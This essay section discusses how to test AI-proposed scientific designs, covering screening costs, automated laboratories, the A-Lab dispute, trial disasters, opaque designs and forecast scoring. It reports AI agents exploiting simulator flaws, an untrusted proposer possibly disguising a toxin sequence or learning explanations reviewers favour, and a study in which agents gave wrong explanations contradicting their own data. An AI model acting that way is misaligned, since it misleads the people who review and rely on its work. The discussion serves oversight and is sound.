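The evidence supports the claim that AI systems generate far more candidates than anyone tests, but it doesn't show how quickly the backlog is growing. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect physical tests to stay expensive without major investment in laboratories. They mention human genome sequencing as an exception, since its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

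### Choosing 50 proposals out of 5,000

Suppose a laboratory can test 50 proposals a year, at $20,000 each, and an AI system delivers 5,000 a year, of which 1% are good. After the first year, 4,950 proposals remain untested, enough to occupy the laboratory for another 99 years. Even a laboratory ten times as fast would leave 90% of each year's proposals untested. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes the resulting problem as deciding which experimental information to acquire next and how much to invest in getting it.

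If the laboratory picks its 50 proposals at random, it will test a good one only about every other year. Now suppose that a cheap computer model ranks all 5,000 and that 10 of its top 50 are good. If the experiment has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the average results are as follows:

| | Chosen at random | Top 50 in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals tested | 0.5 | 10 |
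| Good proposals that pass | 0.4 | 8 |
| Wrong proposals that pass | 2.5 | 2 |
| Chance that a pass is right | 14% | 80% |

The experiment is the same in both columns, so the higher confidence in a pass comes entirely from the ranking. If the ranking is no better than chance but the laboratory believes it works this well, the laboratory will put 80% confidence in results that deserve 14%. With a proof checker, a bad ranking would only waste time, because the checker would reject the worthless candidates.

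The laboratory can detect a useless ranking fairly easily, because it would see about three passes a year instead of ten. Finding out which good proposals a ranking wrongly excludes is much harder. In this example, the laboratory never tests 40 of the 50 good proposals. It could use ten of its 50 tests on randomly chosen proposals from further down the list, but it would then miss about two good ones from the top. Even with a perfect test, ten failures in a row would rule out only a share of good proposals above 26% in that part of the list, and the actual share is below 1%.

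*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests that reserved capacity is better used for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. For instance, if the ranking favours enzymes that bind tightly to plastic, biologists could test some that bind loosely. Several good results among those would show that the ranking relies on a wrong assumption, that tight binding makes a better enzyme.

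Current rankings don't deserve much trust. On a benchmark described in the same paper, scoring hypotheses by confidence worked better than asking a language model to judge them, but was still far from reliable. The benchmark also used hypotheses that researchers had already published. Agreement among several models is weak evidence if they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. Even in a good ranking, the top candidates' scores tend to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse.

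### When a screen is worth its cost

Let *C* be the cost of an experiment and *c* the cost of screening one proposal, for example with a simulation. Let *s* be the share of all proposals that pass the screen and *q* the share of good proposals that pass. For each proposal screened, the laboratory spends *c* + *sC* and keeps a fraction *q* of the good ones. Without the screen, it would spend *C* per proposal and keep them all. The screen lowers the cost per good proposal if

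*c* < (*q* − *s*)*C*

A screen that chooses at random passes the same share of good proposals (*q*) as of all proposals (*s*), so it isn't worth paying for. In the example, *q* is 20% and *s* is 1%, so a screen is worth up to 19% of the cost of an experiment, or $3,800 per proposal. A screen that costs $10 per proposal reduces the cost of finding a good proposal that passes the experiment from $2.5 million to about $131,000.

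This calculation assumes that proposals cost almost nothing, so losing four out of five good ones does little harm. If a disease has only a few promising treatments, a screen this strict could reject them all. The calculation also assumes that the screen's errors are independent of the experiment's.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters, not as replacements for experiments, partly because AI agents are good at finding and exploiting flaws in simulations. Existing data can serve as a filter too. Health records may show that patients who took a certain drug recovered more often. That is a reason to test the drug, but those patients may have been healthier to begin with.

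### What automated laboratories can speed up

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the software should also consider how long each experiment takes and what resources it needs. A one-day experiment can be a better choice than a one-month experiment that would give slightly more information.

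A laboratory called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When the Laboratory Chooses Its Next Experiment* (2026, in Arabic). The laboratory carried out the reactions in tiny droplets, measured the products automatically and adjusted the recipe after each round.

*The lab OS wars* (Buntz, 2026) describes a larger experiment that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed 36,000 reactions for making proteins, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. People only prepared the chemicals and loaded the plates. The companies reported costs about 40% below the previous best.

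In both cases, the system proposed recipes before anyone knew how they would perform, so these are real tests of its proposals. But the tasks were unusually well suited to automation because the reactions were short and machines could measure the results. Ginkgo also made its proteins without living cells, so it didn't have to wait for cells to grow.

Automation can't always shorten a test by much. Suppose a test takes one day of handling and 20 days of cell growth. A robot that does the handling ten times as fast reduces the total from 21 days to 20.1. The laboratory can test many more candidates at once, but if each design depends on the previous result, it can complete only 18 rounds a year instead of 17.

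Other tests depend on the seasons or the course of a disease. Farmers in many regions can grow maize only once a year, and a field test of drought resistance also needs a dry year. A trial of a drug meant to slow a disease must last long enough for untreated patients to get noticeably worse.

Clinical trials also need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that personalised medicine could make them harder to find. A group of hospitals that can recruit 300 patients with a disease each year can fill a 300-patient trial in a year, but if the treatment is suitable for only one patient in ten, recruitment takes ten years.

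Laboratory handling is not yet fully automatic. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* reports that automation lets researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory run 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand, but that preparing an experiment for the robot can take weeks. The laboratory developed AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for the robot. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that in a test with five experiments, the instructions for four loaded correctly every time, but the robot fully carried out only two.

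A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids. Its robots then tested hypotheses about five of those amino acids (*Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, The Brighter Side of News). People still did some of the physical work and set the limits of the research.

Most of these laboratories also choose only among experiments that people have defined in advance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes this from inventing a new measurement when the existing ones can't distinguish between competing hypotheses. A faster robot doesn't help if its instruments can't make the measurement needed.

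### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute about an automated laboratory concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) describes how the lab made solid materials that a computer had predicted to be stable. Robots processed powders, and software interpreted the results and chose what to try next. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

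To identify a product, the laboratory sent X-rays through the powder and recorded the scattering pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software then adjusted a model of the crystal until the pattern calculated from it matched the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all the products and concluded that none was new. They found automated Rietveld refinement unreliable and objected that the predictions ignored disorder, in which two elements can share the same positions in a crystal at random instead of each having its own. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had misidentified as new, ordered ones.

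Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied with more data to support the original identifications. He said that a person could certainly do a better refinement, but that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This argument is reasonable for a robotics demonstration, but the published claim was about new materials.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published *Author Correction*, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) dates to January 2026. They report that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while four remained inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

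The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. It is less clear how many of the intended compounds the laboratory made. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis, but the original team did it. Its 90% success rate is also hard to reconcile with the critics' view that two thirds of the products were disordered. Another kind of measurement, such as neutron scattering, might help, because it can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

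The disagreement is about what the X-ray patterns mean. Nobody disputes that the robots made real powders or that the patterns are real. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) takes the case as evidence that a physical experiment doesn't remove the risk of misinterpretation. A false-positive rate that covers only measurement errors is too low, because a correct measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

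The A-Lab's predictions contained only ordered crystals, and the software that analysed the products didn't account for disorder either. Repeating the experiments in the same laboratory would therefore have reproduced the mistake. The critics found it because they could reanalyse the data with different assumptions.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an AI agent that interpreted chemical measurements, identified failed experiments and ranked several oxidants, chemicals that take electrons from other substances. An ordinary signal-analysis program produced the same ranking, and chemists confirmed the agent's interpretations. This is good evidence that the agent analysed those reactions correctly. In a laboratory that tests thousands of samples, chemists can't check every result, but they can check a random selection and any result on which an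 important decision depends.

### When the test itself does harm

To test a drug, doctors have to give it to people before they know whether it is safe. Checking a proof, by contrast, has almost no effect outside the computer. The checker rejects a wrong proof without anyone having to run the program it describes.

In March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero. It was supposed to treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia by activating certain immune cells. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo, with about ten minutes between one man and the next. The six given the drug became ill within about 90 minutes. Their immune systems released huge amounts of signalling proteins, several of their organs failed, and they needed intensive care. All six survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and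 toes.

The animal tests could not reveal the danger because, as later research found, the drug's target was missing from an important group of the monkeys' immune cells. The men's starting dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, had seemed very cautious because monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much without apparent harm. The usual method at the time, which adjusted the safe animal dose for differences in body size and divided it by at least ten, would have allowed a dose 16 times higher than the one the men received.

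A simple calculation would have given a better warning. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram is 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man. In about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this is a concentration of about 19 nanomolar. The antibody occupies half its targets at about 1.9 nanomolar, so the share occupied was about

19 / (19 + 1.9) = 91%

The men's first dose therefore produced nearly the maximum effect. About a hundredth of that dose would have occupied only 10% of the targets.

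An expert group appointed by the British government recommended changes later that year, and European guidelines followed in 2007. For high-risk drugs, researchers should estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people and take it into account when choosing the first dose. They should also treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next. In the London trial, waiting two hours would probably have spared five of the six men.

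These precautions take time. If researchers start at a hundredth of a dose and double it at each step, they need seven steps to reach the original dose. At a week per step, this adds almost two months to the trial. But the slower approach can also keep researchers from abandoning a useful drug. Researchers later gave the same antibody to healthy volunteers, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and did not see such a reaction.

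The guidelines didn't prevent another disaster, in Rennes, France, in January 2016. Volunteers were taking repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial. Lower doses had caused no serious harm. In the group on the highest repeated dose, one man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and the others received another dose the next morning. He later died, and several of the others suffered neurological damage. European regulators then revised the guidelines to put more emphasis on repeated doses and on rules for stopping a trial.

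### Staged exposure

Researchers can put simulations and contained tests before a staged release like the one described for insulin pumps.

| Stage | Who or what is at risk | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Almost nothing | Whatever the model leaves out |
| Contained test | Cells, animals, equipment and laboratory staff | Effects outside the laboratory |
| Small trial | A few volunteers or one site | Rare and slow harms |
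| Wider release | Everyone exposed | Harms that nobody is looking for |

Testing a drug on successively larger groups protects people well against common harms but hardly at all against rare ones. Suppose a drug seriously harms 10% of the people who take it. If 1,111 people take it at once, about 111 are harmed. If researchers instead treat groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in turn, and stop after the first group in which anyone is harmed, about four people are harmed on average. But if the drug harms one person in 1,000, treating everyone at once harms about 1.1 people on average, and treating them in stages harms about 1.0.

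Even a contained test needs some preparation when the artifact comes from an untrusted AI system. A DNA sequence described as coding for an enzyme that breaks down plastic might instead code for a toxin, by mistake or on purpose. Biologists should compare the sequence with known dangerous ones before making it, and handle the first sample as if the description might be wrong.

Automated laboratories add another danger. Having an AI system hand over artifacts was meant to keep it from acting on the world directly, but if the system also chooses the experiments and controls the robots, it acts on the world before anyone has checked its output. To restrict this, Liu and colleagues let their agent request measurements within limits set by people, and require authorisation for operations that change the state of the laboratory. Computer checks can exclude many faulty procedures before a robot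 runs them, but a technically correct procedure can still produce something dangerous.

### Tests with no safe small version

Using a small amount doesn't necessarily keep a test small, because organisms can reproduce. If a released microbe doubles once a day, one cell can become a trillion in 40 days. Researchers could limit its growth by making it depend on a nutrient not found in the wild, but they would first have to show in a closed container that it can't evolve to grow without that nutrient.

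Some effects appear only at full scale. Suppose an AI system designs a way to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Researchers could release a few kilograms to study how the particles behave, but this would reveal almost nothing about the method's effect on rainfall in India. A test large enough to distinguish that effect from normal weather variation would have to run for years and affect millions of people, so it would hardly differ from using the method.

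Some predictions can be tested only by making the dangerous thing they describe. In 2011, two research groups reported that they had altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. This answered an important scientific question, but it also created viruses that might have caused a pandemic if they had escaped. Flu researchers paused such work for about a year while governments and scientists discussed the risks. An AI system could predict many similar mutations, and it wouldn't be safe to make every virus to check them. Researchers can often test part of a prediction with harmless material, for instance whether a single viral protein binds to human cells, but this doesn't establish how well the complete virus would spread.

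Sometimes people can change what they ask the AI for to make a safe test possible. A company could ask for an enzyme that breaks down plastic in a closed tank instead of a microbe that does so in the sea. If the test goes wrong, the company can stop the process, treat the contents and clean the tank.

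## Designs with and without a testable explanation

If an enzyme passes its test in a closed tank, the recycling company knows that it works in that tank, on that waste and at that temperature. To use it at a higher temperature or on another plastic, the company has to test it again or rely on an explanation of how it works.

A *mechanistic rationale* is an explanation of why a design works that implies further testable predictions. Suppose the AI system's explanation for its enzyme design is that one particular amino acid cuts the plastic. This implies that replacing that amino acid with a different one will stop the enzyme from working, which biologists can check in a week or two. If the explanation is only that the enzyme's structure is "optimised for plastic", no experiment could contradict it.

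A design is *opaque* if it works but nobody has a testable explanation of why. It can stop being opaque if someone later finds one. Whether a design is opaque has little to do with how it was produced, since engineers may be able to analyse a design even if nobody understands the neural network that generated it.

### An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the classic opaque design. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a 10 × 10 corner of a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, which would have made the task easy. The task was hard without one because each cell reacted in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone took about 100,000 nanoseconds. The algorithm tested every candidate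 on the real chip, and after two to three weeks and 5,000 generations it produced a circuit that appeared to work perfectly.

Thompson could hold the outputs of 68 of the 100 cells constant without affecting the circuit's performance. A few of the remaining 32 had no connection through which they could influence the circuit's output, but it still performed worse when he held theirs constant. He suspected that these cells acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

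The circuit worked over the 10 °C range it had been exposed to during evolution, but made errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson loaded the same design into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

An engineer would normally explain a circuit with its wiring diagram, but this circuit's diagram wrongly suggested that the unconnected cells were useless. Researchers later simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate components, but neither version worked. They never fully discovered how the original measured the length of a cycle, but they did find that it returns to the same stable state in every cycle of the input. Even this partial explanation is useful to users, because it means the circuit is unlikely to develop a fault after months of normal operation.

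NASA used similar algorithms to design an antenna for three small satellites. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the result as an "organic-looking structure" that experts would probably not have produced. The antenna has four identical arms of bent wire, and nobody can easily say what a particular bend is for.

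The algorithms scored each antenna with a simulator that uses known physics to calculate how currents in a wire radiate. To allow for imperfect manufacturing, one algorithm also varied the joint angles and wire thicknesses slightly and kept each design's worst score. The engineers then built the best designs and measured one in a test chamber. Lohn and colleagues report that it met all the performance requirements, although the reflected signal was slightly above the limit, which they attributed to the test equipment.

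When the mission's requirements changed, the team evolved new antennas within a month. The satellites launched on March 22, 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) found that laboratory results for evolved antennas matched the simulations well and recommended the method wherever fast and accurate simulators exist.

The antenna has a rationale even though its shape looks arbitrary. Engineers can calculate how strongly it should transmit at an angle nobody has measured, or what should happen if a wire bends during launch. The search that produced the antenna ran in a simulator and could use only the effects the simulator included, whereas Thompson's search ran on a real chip and could use any physical effect in the chip.

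### Wireless chips and antibiotics

AI-designed wireless chips are closer to the antenna, although their inventors often describe them as incomprehensible. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Some of their metal parts look like QR codes because the algorithm divides an area into tiles and fills some of them with metal. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a newer method that works on several layers of metal at once, which makes the designs even harder to interpret.

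Engineers can simulate what an AI-designed part will do without knowing why it does it. The simulation is often sufficient, but not when a part fails after manufacture and they have to find the cause.

One way to learn more about a design is to measure what happens inside the device. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, built an AI-designed filter that passes signals up to 7 GHz and blocks those above 9.5 GHz. They scanned the electric field above it with a small glass probe. At frequencies the filter passes, the field followed a continuous path of metal from the input to the output. Near the cut-off, the field formed standing waves like those in some conventional filters.

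The researchers think that isolated tiles beside the path slow the wave down. They proposed this explanation after seeing the measurements, so it still needs its own test. For example, they could predict how far the cut-off will move if they remove those tiles, then build the filter without them and measure the cut-off.

A language model can also suggest explanations. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layouts of 22 parts and asked it to describe each as an ordinary circuit and predict its behaviour, without a calculator or simulator. It traced the connections correctly in all 22. On eight parts designed by an evolutionary algorithm, its average error in predicting electrical impedance was 0.30 on a standard scale, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess. But it placed features about 16% too low in frequency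 and misjudged the intended frequency of all five parts designed for 40 GHz.

Because the model had to state the circuit behind each prediction, Zhou and Sengupta could simulate that circuit separately. They found that most of the error came from the circuit rather than from the model's arithmetic, which they could not have learned from the predictions alone.

They also asked the model to repair seven failing designs, allowing up to five simulations and twelve changed tiles for each. It improved all seven and brought five within their specifications. The repairs are useful but are weaker evidence for the explanations than the predictions are, because the model had feedback from the simulations on whether its changes were helping.

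In drug research, an explanation may identify the part of a molecule that matters. In a study published in *Nature* in 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues tested about 39,000 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and trained neural networks on the results. The networks then assessed 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, an algorithm looked for a small part of the molecule that was enough by itself for the networks to predict antibiotic activity.

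Such a part explains the networks' predictions, but the networks could be wrong about the chemistry. It also implies that other molecules containing the same part should kill the bacteria. The researchers tested 283 compounds and found a new class of antibiotics that worked against resistant infections in mice. Further experiments suggested that these compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, which would explain how the drugs themselves work.

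### What a rationale adds to a test

People can use the rationale for a design to predict where it should stop working. Thompson knew that his circuit had no clock and that the speed of its components depended on temperature, so he wasn't surprised that it failed when hot or cold. If an enzyme designer explains that two weak bonds hold the enzyme in shape, biologists can estimate the temperature at which those bonds break and test the enzyme just below and just above it. Without the explanation, they might test at 50, 60 and 70 °C and not learn that the enzyme fails suddenly at 64 °C.

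Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise could let people extrapolate from tests on a limited range of inputs to a broader range. The theory would itself need testing across the broader range.

A rationale can also help a reviewer notice an unwanted function. Many enzymes that break down plastic bottles do so by cutting ester bonds, which fats also contain. A reviewer who knows the mechanism will ask whether the enzyme also attacks fats, and the company can test this before its workers handle the enzyme.

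Experimenters should also check the parts of a design that the rationale doesn't cover. If an AI system delivers a 3,000-letter DNA sequence for an enzyme and explains what 900 of the letters do, biologists can remove the rest and see whether the enzyme still works. If it does, they should use the shorter sequence. This is a good precaution against an untrusted proposer, but it isn't complete, because the 900 letters could have a second function that the explanation leaves out.

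### How confirmed predictions add up

Suppose a prediction comes true with probability *p* if the rationale is right and with probability *q* if it is wrong. When the prediction comes true, the odds that the rationale is right increase by a factor of *p*/*q*, just as they do for a hypothesis that passes a test. After *k* independent predictions of this kind have come true,

*new odds* = *old odds* × (*p*/*q*)ᵏ

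If *p* is 90% and *q* is 30%, each success triples the odds and each failure divides them by seven. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, four successes multiply the odds by 81, to 9 to 1, which raises the probability from 10% to 90%.

The result depends heavily on *q*. If a wrong rationale would still get the predictions right 80% of the time, four successes raise the probability that the rationale is correct only from 10% to 15%. "The enzyme will work better in warm water than in ice water" is a safe prediction of this kind because it holds for most enzymes. "The enzyme will stop working if this one amino acid changes" is riskier and therefore more informative, especially if similar changes elsewhere leave the enzyme working.

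As with repeated tests of a hypothesis, the multiplication works only if the errors are independent. Testing the same amino acid change in two laboratories doesn't test two independent predictions, because any rival explanation of the first result also explains the second.

Data that the proposer used to build the rationale don't count as evidence for it. A curve drawn through four points will fit them whether or not it describes the real relationship. For those points, *p* and *q* are both 1, so the odds don't change. The same applies if an AI system writes 50 explanations and keeps the one that fits the existing measurements. It can also apply to published results in a language model's training data, even if nobody mentioned them in the prompt.

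Confidence in the rationale matters mainly for untested conditions. Suppose the enzyme has a 95% chance of working at a new temperature if the rationale is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. If the rationale has a 10% chance of being right, the enzyme has a 54.5% chance of working there. If four confirmed predictions raise the rationale's chance of being right to 90%, the enzyme's chance of working rises to 90.5%.

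### Did theory make bridges safer?

Dalrymple and colleagues credit theory with reducing the rate of bridge failures since the 1870s from about 25% to below 0.4% per decade. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from theory.

The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the first covers new bridges and the second seems to cover bridges of all ages. If bad bridges tend to collapse early, a group that includes many old bridges will have a lower failure rate even if engineers have learned nothing.

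Steel also replaced iron, manufacturers tested their materials, and governments required inspections. Engineers in the 1870s already knew how to calculate the forces in many kinds of bridge. When the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm in 1879 with a train on it, the inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained". The designer had made no special allowance for wind. A better calculation, with good measurements of wind pressure, could have corrected that, but it would not have repaired the faulty ironwork.

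Better theory even contributed to one famous collapse. By the 1930s, engineers could calculate the forces in suspension bridges more accurately, which encouraged them to build lighter and more slender decks. One such deck, on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after the bridge opened. The calculations had covered the steady push of the wind, but not how the wind and a moving deck could reinforce each other. Engineers have since tested models of such bridges in wind tunnels.

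The bridge example therefore supports a narrower claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Nobody can build a large bridge a hundred times to see how often it falls down, so engineers need theory to predict from tests on steel bars and models how the real bridge will behave. The failure figures don't show how well theory would do without those tests, or without inspections afterwards.

### The case against demanding a rationale

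Doctors often use drugs without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London discusses such drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so careful tests of a system's accuracy should count for more than an explanation of how it works.

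Plausible explanations have also led to a lot of harm. The heart rhythm drugs in "When the test measures something other than the goal" had a convincing rationale. So did the advice, common from the 1950s to the 1980s, to put babies to sleep on their fronts so that they wouldn't choke if they vomited. But babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that acting on the evidence available by 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain.

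In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson defended the opposite view. According to the *Russo-Williamson thesis*, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that some mechanism connects them. One of their examples was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who in 1847 made his colleagues wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour. The share of mothers who died in his clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors still rejected his explanation, partly because they knew of no mechanism that could account for it.

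Critics of the thesis argue from the same case that the fall in deaths was reason enough to wash hands, and that people died because doctors waited for a mechanism. Defenders can reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. But a good enough trial also provides that evidence, so on this reading the thesis hardly rules out opaque treatments.

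The critics are right about cases like Semmelweis's, where the treatment was cheap, the effect was large and doctors would use it under the same conditions. Their argument is weaker for a new AI design. Aspirin is a poor precedent for an unexplained molecule that has been through one trial, because millions of people had taken aspirin over several decades before anyone explained how it worked. The babies' case is also weak evidence against rationales that have passed tests, since nobody had compared death rates before giving the advice.

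### Right results with wrong explanations

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) tested whether AI agents give correct explanations for their own results. The agents worked with a simulated light detector buried in ice. A muon or electron passing through ice at high speed produces a flash of light. The agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could show which of the two particles had passed.

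One good way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its path that directs light at the detector produces a sharp initial burst. An electron produces a compact shower of particles whose light is spread over about 10 nanoseconds. The share is therefore higher for muons, as long as enough photons arrive to measure it.

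Eulig ran 20 episodes (complete attempts by an agent) with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two versions of Gemini 2.5. Eulig counted an explanation as wrong if the agent's result held up but the explanation contradicted the agent's own data or claimed more than the data supported.

| Instructions | Wrong explanations, Claude | Wrong explanations, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
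| Five required steps | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Good measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false hint | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The three Claude agents that went wrong on the open question all made the same mistake. For each event, they calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of the time between the first and last photon. At 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated the two well. The agents explained this by saying that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

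The same data showed the reverse, with 37% of the muons' photons arriving within the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of the electrons'. The agents' measure worked because electrons produced about eight times as many photons at that distance. With so many photons, a few usually arrived very late, which stretched the total time and put most of the others in its first quarter. At 25 metres, both particles produced only a few photons per event, and the share in the first quarter was 51% for each. The agents' explanation gave no reason to expect this.

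All five Claude agents that received the partly false hint rejected the false part after checking it. One then defended a different measure by claiming that muon light has a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure at 10 metres was 6.7 nanoseconds.

Eulig proposes a *regime-shift test* for such claims. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to make a prediction for a nearby condition that the agent did not use as support, then checks the prediction against a simulation of that condition. For example, if an agent says that muon light is always more spread out, the reviewer checks whether this holds at another distance. If the prediction fails, a person examines the claim before anyone relies on it.

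This test caught four of the seven wrong explanations. The data contradicting those four were already in the agent's results. Eulig caught the other three by calculating the share in the first nanosecond, which works only if someone already knows the right measure.

The study doesn't show how common the problem is. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's rate of 4 in 20 runs from about 6% to 44%, all the episodes concerned one simulation, and newer models have come out since. Eulig alone judged the explanations and devised the two tests afterward, so the fact that they caught all seven is weak evidence of how many they would catch in new cases. Eulig claims only that the failure exists, and the recalculated figures support that well.

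Passing the regime-shift test is also only modest evidence for the explanation. If the explanation predicts only which of two numbers will be larger, a wrong explanation will be right about half the time, so a pass can at most double the odds that the explanation is correct. Predicting the size of the difference would be a harder test. The reviewer should choose the new condition, because an agent could choose one where it expects to pass.

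### When to ask for a rationale

Eulig accepts that checking results is often enough if people will use a system under the conditions in which they tested it. This applies to the recycling company if it runs the enzyme in a closed tank, on the same mix of waste and at the same temperature as in a long trial. A correct explanation might help with the next design, but the company doesn't need one to rely on this enzyme.

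The company does need an explanation if it wants to build a tank ten times as large, where some of the waste will get hotter than in any test. Suppose the explanation implies that the enzyme loses its shape at 72 °C, and that changing one amino acid lowers that temperature to 65 °C. If the proposer states both figures and biologists then confirm them, the company has good reason to keep the hottest part of the tank well below 72 °C. It should still measure the temperature there, since the explanation doesn't predict how hot the tank will get.

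An explanation with no confirmed predictions can make reviewers more confident than the tests justify. A proposer trained to get its designs accepted may learn which explanations reviewers like. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for written predictions before the experiment, judging the test results before reading the explanation, and adding at least one test that the proposer didn't suggest.

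If the proposer can't name a result that would count against its explanation, the company should treat the enzyme as opaque and use it only under conditions in which it has been tested.

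## Scoring predictions and building a track record

The recycling company could also ask an AI system how likely its enzyme is to last six months in the tank. If the system answers 70% and the enzyme fails, that one failure doesn't show the forecast was wrong. The company can judge the system only by scoring many forecasts, and some scoring formulas reward exaggerated probabilities.

### Formulas that reward honest forecasts

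Suppose the penalty for a forecast is its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance then expects a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting the probability they really hold. The best known is the *Brier score*, which squares the distance. If a forecaster thinks the event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected penalty is

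*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Multiplying this out gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², which is the same as

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. Any other report raises the expected score by the square of the difference between *q* and *p*. The forecaster in the example expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

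The *logarithmic score* is also proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope with respect to *q*, −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on unlikely events. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic penalty.

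### Calibration and telling cases apart

Forecasts are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, events with a 30% forecast should happen in 30% of similar situations (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*). Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30% of drugs succeed, a forecaster who says 30% for every drug is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a company choose among them.

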